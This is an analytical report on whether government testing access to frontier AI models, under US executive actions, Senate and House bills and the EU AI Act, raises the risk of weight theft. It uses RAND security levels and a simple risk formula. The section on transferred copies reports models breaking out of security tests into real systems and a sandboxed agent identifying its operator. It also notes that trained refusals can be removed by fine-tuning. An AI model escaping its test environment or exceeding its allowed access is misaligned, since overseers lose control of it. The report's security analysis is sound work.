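# Does compelled government access to frontier AI models increase the risk of weight theft?

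## What are model weights, and what counts as government access to a model?

Government testers sometimes examine a new AI model before its release for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Much of this testing has relied on voluntary agreements, but some laws and bills would make it compulsory. One objection is that compulsory testing could make theft more likely. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are expensive to build and worth stealing, and a government that holds a copy of one, or a special login to one, gives thieves another place to attack.

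The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

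### Weights, and why their theft is permanent

A language model is a mathematical function. It turns text into numbers, combines them with billions or trillions of other numbers, called weights, and uses the result to choose the next piece of text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model answers well, so they contain whatever the model has learned. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI developer. The rest of what a thief would need is small by comparison. RAND noted that a thief might be able to infer the architecture, the plan by which the model combines its numbers, from the weights.

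Makers of closed models do not disclose parameter counts, as *AlienBench* (2026) notes of systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, so the firmest figure for the size of a frontier model's weights comes from a model that anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which performed close to the leading closed models of that summer. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights and a score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That is consistent with how Moonshot stores most of the weights, at four bits (half a byte) each, which comes to about 1.4 terabytes before overheads. At sixteen bits per weight, the same model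 would fill 5.6 terabytes.

Outside estimates put somewhat older closed models at similar sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimated size from how many facts a model can recall, using 93 open models for calibration. It put a group that includes GPT-5 Pro and Grok-4 between 0.6 and 2.2 trillion weights, with wide margins of error. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) used memorised text and put the minimum sizes of the main Google and Anthropic models above 400 billion weights. A frontier model's file is therefore probably between a few hundred gigabytes and several terabytes, small enough for a person to carry out of a building on one or two portable drives.

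Large model weights are somewhat harder to steal over a network because they take longer to copy. Copying Kimi K3 takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but nearly five months if the connection is capped at one megabit per second. RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders for this reason, and its stricter recommendations include hardware that limits how fast data can leave. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought they were an excellent defence that would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would disrupt legitimate use.

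Once a copy of a model's weights is out, the developer can't get it back. Cancelling a stolen password or fixing a software flaw doesn't affect a copy on someone else's computer. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the original stays in place. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to an early customer, and the leaks came from those copies. Neither recipient was a government agency, but critics of government access worry that copies given to agencies could leak in the same way.

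The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some of these are filters and monitoring systems that run alongside the model on the developer's computers, so a thief who takes only the weights leaves them behind. Others are refusals trained into the weights, which the thief can remove by training the model further on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Hobbyists routinely do this to open models and publish the results.

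Running a stolen model costs little compared with training one. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while RAND estimated in 2024 that generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) cost less than half a cent. A thief would still need powerful hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3. Its model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 chips as a compatible machine, which is well beyond a home computer but far short of what training requires. On the day of the post about Kimi K3's release, Willison observed that seven providers were already selling access to it through one online marketplace. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes possession of the file as "immediate, deployable capability".

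### Losses that are not theft of the weights

Government access could also lead to losses in which nobody takes the file, and arguments about security often run these together with weight theft.

A privileged version is an unreleased model, or one with some safeguards removed, that the developer has opened to testers but not to the public. An intruder who steals a tester's login can query that version for as long as the login works. This can cause serious harm, since the intruder may get help that is blocked in the public version. But the developer can see the traffic and shut the account, leaving the intruder with only the answers already collected.

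A spy might instead steal training methods or code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these "algorithmic insights" and find them harder to guard than weights, because they are found in documents, source code and people's heads, and some could be explained in a short conversation. Stolen weights let a thief use one model, but a better training method improves every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers, data and engineers to apply it. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

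A rival can also imitate a model through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six firms based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND lists distillation among its routes to weight theft, but the two are better kept separate when judging government access, because distillation needs only an account and produces a different model rather than a copy. Official testing barely changes the likelihood of distillation, unless an intruder collects answers from a version that the public cannot use.

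### The ladder of access

"Government access" ranges from reading a developer's test results to holding the weights file. The table below orders five arrangements by how much they expose the weights. "Second copy" means a copy outside the developer's control, because a developer that serves a popular model already keeps many copies on its own machines.

| Access | What officials get | Who controls the computer | Second copy? |
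|---|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Test results, safety plans, accounts of how the model was made | The developer; officials never touch the model | No |
| Remote questions to the public version | The answers any customer would get | The developer | No |
| Remote use of a privileged version | Answers from an unreleased or less restricted model | The developer | No |
| On-premises inspection of internals | A view of the weights and inner workings, on the developer's site or on computers it controls | The developer | No, unless someone smuggles one out |
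| Weight transfer | The file itself | The agency | Yes |

No one can run a model from documents about it, though a detailed account of its training can reveal methods. Querying the public version adds almost no exposure, because every customer, including hostile ones, can already do so.

Privileged access creates new logins for people the developer does not employ. The weights are not moved, so a thief who used one of these logins would still need a second security flaw to reach the file. Such access conflicts with RAND's recommendation to avoid interactions with a model that bypass monitoring or constraints. Testers often want such interactions because a filter that blocks a dangerous answer also hides whether the model could have given it.

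Up to this point testers have black-box access, meaning that they see only questions and answers. Inspection of internals is white-box access: testers can also look at the weights or alter them. RAND advises developers to let authorised staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and judges that most uses do not need free access to the whole file. A visiting tester with white-box tools may need more than most. Each visitor also adds to the number of people with access, and RAND's experts disagreed sharply about that number. Some insisted that a developer cannot secure its weights unless it cuts the list to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. (RAND's own term "on-premises deployment" means something else, a model that another organisation runs independently, which is closer to weight transfer.)

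Weight transfer is a different kind of access because it gives the agency a copy that the developer's defences don't protect. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among 38 routes to theft. However well the developer guards its own copy, a thief can go after the other one. The agency might guard its copy better than the developer does, but there would still be two places to attack.

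Levels of access differ in what officials receive, and a law could require any of them. A statute that requires "access" without defining it leaves open whether the agency gets a login to use the model or a copy of the weights on a hard drive.

### RAND's security levels

To compare a developer's defences with an agency's, one needs a common scale, and the usual one comes from RAND's 2024 study. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which pairs a set of defences with the attacker they should stop:

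- SL1 can probably stop amateurs, roughly one person with some training who spends several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic professionals, such as a capable lone hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3 can probably stop criminal syndicates, on the order of ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million, as well as insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
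- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, each comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million and the legal cover of a state.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted these definitions unchanged in 2026. They added a "W", for weights, to the name of each level (WSL1 to WSL5) and introduced a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for training methods. An organisation can be at different levels on the two scales. Most writers still use plain "SL" for weights.

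RAND based the levels partly on interviews with 32 security and AI experts, who mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-funded states. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

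A security level applies to a particular system, not to a whole organisation. If a developer at SL3 gives a copy of its weights to an agency whose test network meets only SL2, a thief who could not have breached the developer's defences may be able to steal the agency's copy. If the agency's network meets SL4 instead, its copy is better protected than the developer's, but the developer's copy is no safer than before.

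### Added risk

That last case shows why we need to assess the added risk of theft, not just whether an agency is secure. The added risk is the chance that someone steals the weights if the government has access, minus the chance if it doesn't, assuming the same period and the same attackers.

For weight transfer a little algebra helps. Let *p* be the chance that thieves take the developer's copy within a year, and *q* the chance that they take the agency's. If the two events are independent, the weights stay safe with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the chance of theft rises from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The difference is

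added risk = *q*(1 − *p*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *q*, the chance that the weights are stolen from the agency, is 5 per cent. The second copy then adds 4.5 percentage points to the overall risk of theft if the developer's own chance of losing the weights is 10 per cent, but only 2 points if that chance is 60 per cent. A second copy therefore adds some risk unless *q* is zero, and it adds least where the developer's defences are poor. The agency can reduce *q* by keeping the copy for three weeks instead of a year.

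Thefts of the two copies are not independent in practice. The same software flaw might expose both systems. The second copy would then add less risk than the formula gives, because some of the thieves who reach it would have stolen the weights from the first copy anyway.

Where no second copy exists, *q* drops out and access affects the risk only through *p*. A new login or a visiting inspector might raise *p*. Testers who find and report a weakness in the developer's systems might lower it. If they lowered it enough, the added risk would be negative, which the definition allows.

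The question is how much each level of government access raises the chance that someone steals a frontier model's weights, compared with leaving the model where it is.

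## What do current and proposed rules require developers to hand over?

As of early December 2026, no US federal statute requires AI developers to give government testers access to their models. An executive order invites developers to do so, and several bills on the subject have not passed Congress. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses.

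American states have also passed laws on frontier AI, but these require developers to hand over little that a thief would want. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which gives the government only documents, the lowest level of access.

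### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

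The order does not define "access", so the word could cover anything from a login to a copy of the weights. Officials could have a reason to want a copy if the classified tests cannot leave a classified network.

To protect what developers provide, the order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or leak), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are the right subjects, but "appropriate" leaves the standard open. The order specifies no security level and no deadline for agencies to delete what they hold. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency could not sue for a breach of the order. It would have to rely on other law or on a separate agreement containing the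 same terms.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that gathering sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also noted that participating companies may face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The answers would be more useful for stealing training methods than for stealing weights. The government could therefore accumulate information worth stealing even if every developer kept its weights on its own systems.

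The order also opens models to people other than testers. Developers and the government are to choose the trusted partners together, and section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of such operators. Each operator that gets a login adds an account that someone could steal, but does not get a copy of the weights.

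Three days after the order, the president issued National Security Presidential Memorandum-11. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". This access is for use, not testing, but it affects how much risk testing adds. If an agency already runs its own copy of a model for intelligence work, testing that copy adds much less exposure than sending a first copy would. The memorandum also directs agencies to help industry improve the security of data centres and advanced AI, which could make the weights less likely to be stolen from the developer.

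### The unpublished August framework

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. Enterprise DNA (2026), a website on data and AI, reported that the administration had completed it and invited Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to a meeting to review it. The early-access window was still up to 30 days. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 7 August that many details remained confidential.

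The framework's terms were still confidential in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which might lose pre-release access to American models. For assessing the risk of theft, the more basic problem is that outsiders cannot check whether the framework contains the protections that the order called for, or whether "access" means logging in to a model or receiving a copy of its weights.

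Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring federal approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. They also reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, a deadline that seems inconsistent with a voluntary scheme.

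The administration's treatment of Anthropic is another reason to doubt that developers feel free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required the company to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Section 3(c) limits only how officials can interpret one section of one order. It leaves in place whatever other powers they used against Anthropic, and a developer deciding whether to volunteer a model will know that. So the framework is probably less voluntary in practice than on paper. This does not establish whether such pressure changes the security risk.

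### S. 2938: weights on request

The American bill that would require developers to hand over the most is S. 2938, the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

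Every developer of such a system would have to take part. On request, it would also have to provide the Energy Secretary with the "materials and information necessary to carry out the program". The bill lists what these may include:

- the system's underlying code
- the data used to train it
- "model weights or other adjustable parameters"
- the interface or other implementation of the system
- detailed information about its training and architecture

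This list covers nearly everything a thief could want, including the training methods that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to guard than weights. An agency that held all of it would be a more attractive target than one that held only the weights. The code and implementation would save a thief from having to work out how to run the model, and the training data and documentation would help a rival build the next model.

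The bill lets the Secretary choose whether to request weights. It says a request "may include" them, but a request must be for something the programme needs. A cautious Secretary could decide that a login is enough for most tests, or that officials should inspect the weights at the developer's site. But the Secretary could also ask for the file, and the bill would give the developer no grounds for offering an inspection instead.

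Under the bill, a developer that broke the rule would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. A year of fines would total at least $365 million, more than the reported cost of training GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra. The largest developers could perhaps afford that, but the bill would also bar anyone who had not complied from deploying the system, which is a greater threat to a company that depends on selling access to its models.

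In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI interprets the bill as requiring disclosure before deployment, and regrets that it does not cover models in training or used only inside a company. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for strict limits on the development of superhuman AI.) The bill may go further than that. Its ban applies to deployment, but the duty to answer the Secretary's requests does not depend on deployment, and the definition of a developer includes someone who has taken steps to start a training run. The Secretary could arguably ask for the weights of a model not yet offered to any customer. Such a model is the most valuable kind to steal, because no one outside the company has anything like it.

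#### The missing duty to protect them

The bill does not require the department to secure what it receives. A statement near the start declares that the United States must establish "a secure testing and evaluation program", but this is a "sense of Congress", a formal expression of opinion with no legal force. The operative sections set no standard for storing weights, no limit on copies and no rule on when to delete them. Developers would have no right to be told if the department lost their models. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill does not specify what would then happen to the weights the department held.

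Two provisions affect security indirectly. The Energy Department must offer "classified" testing, which suggests cleared staff and protected computers. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and has such computers, but the bill does not require it to keep the weights on them. It must also arrange independent assessments by third parties, "to the extent feasible". If those assessors needed the weights and did not work on the department's own machines, there could be a third or fourth copy.

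The Secretary would also have only 90 days from enactment to establish the programme. That is enough time to appoint a director and write some procedures, but very little to build a facility that could stop the leading state attackers.

General law would fill part of the gap. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires every agency to protect its information in proportion to the harm that a loss would cause. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without authority. These laws would apply to model weights even if S. 2938 never mentioned them, so the department would still have to protect the weights. But they are weak substitutes for a specific rule. The information security law largely lets the agency decide how much protection is appropriate, and the Trade Secrets Act punishes officials who leak secrets but does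 not address a foreign intelligence service breaking into an official's network.

Supporters of the bill have said little about the omission. MIRI's article describes "a handful of small issues" and discusses two ways to develop the bill, international coordination and the monitoring of training and internal use, neither of which concerns securing the weights. An amendment could easily fix the omission, since requiring secure storage would not conflict with the bill's purpose.

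The Senate has not passed the bill. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, apparently this one, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

### Bills that bring in evaluators and verifiers

Other proposals focus on how long officials can examine a model, or on who examines it. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a bill giving the government 45 days of access, compared with 30 in the executive order. Opponents blocked the bill on 29 September 2026. The length of access matters most if the agency has a copy of the model, because thieves would then have 45 days to try to steal it instead of 30.

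Three more bills took shape in November and December. Hashim and colleagues compared them and found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would do the testing, and therefore in who might have access to the weights.

#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. According to the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the bill would include safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious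 and immediate danger. A discussion draft followed in early December.

As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them to customers or internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. CAISI could also require a developer to limit how fast its models' abilities grow.

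The draft falls around the fourth rung, on-premises testing, because government evaluators who work inside the company do not need the weights to leave it. How close they would come to the weights depends on their tools. They might have only a login to the unreleased model, or they might be able to examine its internals. Testing before internal deployment also brings officials in early, when few of the developer's own staff may be using the model and each official makes up a larger share of the people with access.

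The emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this the draft's biggest problem, because AI is advancing quickly. The delay would have some security benefit, since it would give CAISI and the companies time to vet evaluators and prepare places for them to work.

#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by the Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would evaluate the models.

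Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" one of the most promising suggestions and argued that the law should require every company to have them. Such monitors could work without removing a copy of the model. Under a licensing system, however, a developer that cannot sell its model without a favourable report will find it hard to refuse a verifier's request for deeper access.

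#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act exists in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the original as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. It sought uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since produced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws alone, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, the revision relies on independent verification organisations.

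Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers to assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Verifiers would chiefly assess a developer's safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and remedies. They could do much of this from documents and interviews, but licence applicants would also have to set out the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, which implies that some verifiers would test models too.

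This version addresses weight theft more fully than S. 2938 does. A large developer's safety framework would have to cover cybersecurity for its unpublished weights. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their exfiltration, would count as a "critical safety incident", and the Under Secretary would receive reports of such incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Theft from a verifier would also count, because the definition is not limited to the developer's own computers. The Under Secretary would also have to make rules for submitting assessment reports securely, handling other sensitive information and protecting trade secrets.

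The verifier is the weak point because the bill does not require applicants for that role to explain how they would defend their own systems. An applicant's plan must cover its methods, subcontractors and staff qualifications, but security would be required only if the Under Secretary added it by regulation. Without that requirement, a small auditing firm with access to several developers' unreleased models might be easier to attack than either the developers or the government. Having verifiers do the testing instead of the government does not remove the risk that critics associate with government access, since the law would still create an extra point of entry for attackers.

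#### A proposal for resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal posted on the Washington Sun's website in November, also favours sending people to the model. It is not a bill and has no legal force. It calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to publish a common hazard scale for AI within six months. The scale would follow the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Developers of riskier models would need stronger safeguards.

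Independent examiners would work inside the companies to check those safeguards. The proposal compares them to the federal overseers of large banks and nuclear power plants, and to the Pentagon staff in contractors' factories, all of whom work on site. If lawmakers followed the comparison closely, examiners would inspect models and security arrangements at the company, and the weights would stay there.

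None of these bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce their bills, and could change the access provisions.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is already law, and the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office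 can investigate when there is cause, but developers do not have to submit every new model for testing before release.

The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send questions to another, so officials could use one to test a model remotely. Source code is the text of the programs that train or run a model, and a developer can disclose it without disclosing any weights. The Commission could argue that the much broader phrase "further appropriate technical means" covers inspecting a model's internals, or even obtaining a copy of the weights if no other method would work. The article does not mention weights, and a developer could reply that handing them over is not "appropriate" when officials can test the model on the developer's computers.

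The procedure gives developers some warning. Before asking for access, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue about the developer's internal tests and safeguards, which might make access unnecessary. A formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusal. Those fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

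The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation on its behalf. This brings in skills that the AI Office may lack, but it increases the number of people and computers that need protection.

Article 78 requires those who receive information under the Act to respect its confidentiality, including that of trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, which makes it less likely that a second copy of the weights will exist. They must also put in place "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" and delete the data once they no longer need it.

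The Act leaves important details unsettled. "Adequate" could mean protection against an ordinary criminal or against a foreign intelligence service, which are at least two levels apart on RAND's scale. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements for evaluations, including the role of outside experts, to implementing acts, which are secondary rules that the Commission adopts. These could, for example, require outside experts to test a model on the developer's premises.

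### Which texts provide for a copy of the weights?

The table compares the texts that remain in force or under discussion.

| Text | Status, early December 2026 | Binding on developers? | Who gets what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | No | Agencies get undefined "access" for up to 30 days |
| August framework | Complete but unpublished | Formally no; critics call it licensing in practice | Agencies get early access for up to 30 days |
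| S. 2938 | Introduced, not passed | Yes, if passed | The Energy Department gets code, data and weights on request |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if passed | Government evaluators test models inside the company |
| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Yes, if passed | Independent verifiers evaluate models before approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed, not passed | Yes, if passed | Independent verifiers assess developers |
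| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Policy proposal | No | Examiners check safeguards inside the company |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | The Commission gets access by API or "further" technical means, including source code |

Of these, only S. 2938 is known to list weights among the things a developer may have to hand over. The executive order and the AI Act are worded broadly enough to cover a transfer of weights, but neither mentions weights, and either could be carried out without a transfer. The SAFE draft and the November proposal would send the examiner to the developer. Under MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, whether weights are transferred would depend largely on what the verifiers asked for and where they worked.

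The objection that government access creates a second copy to steal applies clearly to only one bill, S. 2938, which would let the Energy Department take the weights themselves. It applies to the other rules only if officials interpret "access" in its broadest sense. S. 2938 also has the weakest protection, because it would not require the department to secure the weights or delete them afterwards. The AI Act, which lists remote testing first, requires officials to do both with whatever they receive.

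## By what routes could government access lead to theft?

If Congress passed S. 2938, the Energy Department could ask every large developer for its weights and gather the leading American models in one place, where the developers would have no say over how they were protected. The security argument against this is that weight theft cannot be undone, so a thief has to succeed only once, against whichever copy is easiest to reach. An agency's copy may be an especially attractive target, because foreign intelligence services already try to enter government networks for other reasons, and a single intrusion could yield several companies' models.

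The argument applies less strongly to testers' logins and site visits, which give an attacker another way to approach the original weights but don't create a second copy.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction, because it is hard to find a published source that makes the whole argument about S. 2938 or Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service came closest, but its warning about federal systems concerned information about models rather than their weights.

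An earlier proposal drew other kinds of objections. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule that would have made developers report regularly on their most powerful models. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, objected to the use of computing thresholds. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, complained about the burden of quarterly reports. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), ITIF, a Washington think tank, asked for adjustments for open-source models. The bureau had at least considered security, since it asked for advice on how to collect and store what companies sent, according to Orrick's *Proposed AI Reporting Requirements Tracking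 the Development of Foundational AI Models* (2024).

That was a sensible thing to ask, because the reports were to cover the developers' cybersecurity. An intruder who read several companies' accounts of their defences could work out which company to attack and where to begin. Reports like these can raise the risk of theft from the developer even if no official accesses a model.

### The life of a transferred copy

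At least one frontier developer has already given a government laboratory its weights. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought the weights of o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed officers. The account comes from cobazpost's *The classified frontier* (2026), a repost of the newsletter Exponential View. The weights had to be carried by hand because Venado, the supercomputer that would run them, is on a classified network that is air-gapped (not connected to outside networks). That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado. OpenAI made this transfer voluntarily, and the laboratory wanted the model for research, not testing. But a copy sent to the Energy Department under S. 2938 would go through much the same stages, each with its own weak point.

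The first route is packaging, which requires someone at the developer to take the entire file out of a system built to prevent its removal. The developer must make an exception to its own controls, which a dishonest employee or an intruder could exploit. Working copies left over from the preparation could also be stolen. Once the package is sealed, encryption protects it as long as the key travels separately.

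According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, developers sometimes give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards so that it can probe for national security risks. If a developer sent the weights of such a version, a thief who took them would not have to train the refusals out.

Transport is probably among the safest stages, because it lasts only hours or days and guards can watch the briefcase carrying the weights the whole way. A developer could instead send the encrypted file over a network, but the agency would then need a machine that accepts data from outside, which attackers could also try to reach.

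Storage lasts much longer, because the agency has to keep the file for weeks or months. It also has to keep the decryption key where its computers can use it, so an intruder who gains administrator privileges may be able to get both the file and the key. Encryption mostly protects against theft of a drive, and much less against an intruder who controls the system that reads it.

Running the model exposes the weights further. Chips ordinarily need the weights in readable form to calculate with them, so someone with full control of the machine may be able to copy them from its memory. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted during processing, is meant to prevent this. The software that testers run around the model can also have flaws. In July 2026, AISI, the British institute, used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations, and in October it published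 an update on security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. In April it had reported that, despite its initial countermeasures, an AI agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. The agent did not steal any weights, but a sandbox that reveals this much to an agent may have other gaps.

The model under test can also escape its test environment by itself. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems while undergoing security tests, most of them by basic means such as exposed credentials. Someone could also send a model's weights out through a connection that lets it reach the internet, and Venado's air gap removes that connection.

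An air gap does not stop insiders from stealing the weights. OpenAI announced that researchers from three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) would share the model on Venado, and that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment. Most of those researchers need only the model's answers. The greater theft risk comes from administrators, repair staff and contractors who can reach the file. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else do so. With 20 such people, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent a year. With 200, it is about 18 per cent. An agency might therefore care more about keeping the access list short than about posting armed guards.

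Backups can copy a model's weights without anyone choosing to. Many systems automatically save their contents to other machines so that they can recover from a failure, and this includes a weights file of several terabytes unless someone excludes it. The backup may sit in another building under weaker protection and remain there after testers have forgotten about it.

Deletion is the last stage and the hardest for an outsider to check, because an agency can show that it destroyed a particular drive or key but cannot prove that no other copy exists. Deleting a file often removes only the computer's record of where the data is, and the data stays until something overwrites it. Destroying every copy of the encryption key works better because it makes all the encrypted copies useless, including those in forgotten backups, but it doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted.

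### What the second copy adds

The real chances of theft are unknown, so the figures in the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a developer has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a year and that thefts from the developer and the agency are independent. The last column gives the chance that thieves get the weights from at least one of them.

| Situation | Developer's chance | Agency's chance | Chance of theft |
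|---|---|---|---|
| No agency copy | 10% | None | 10% |
| Well-guarded agency copy, kept all year | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
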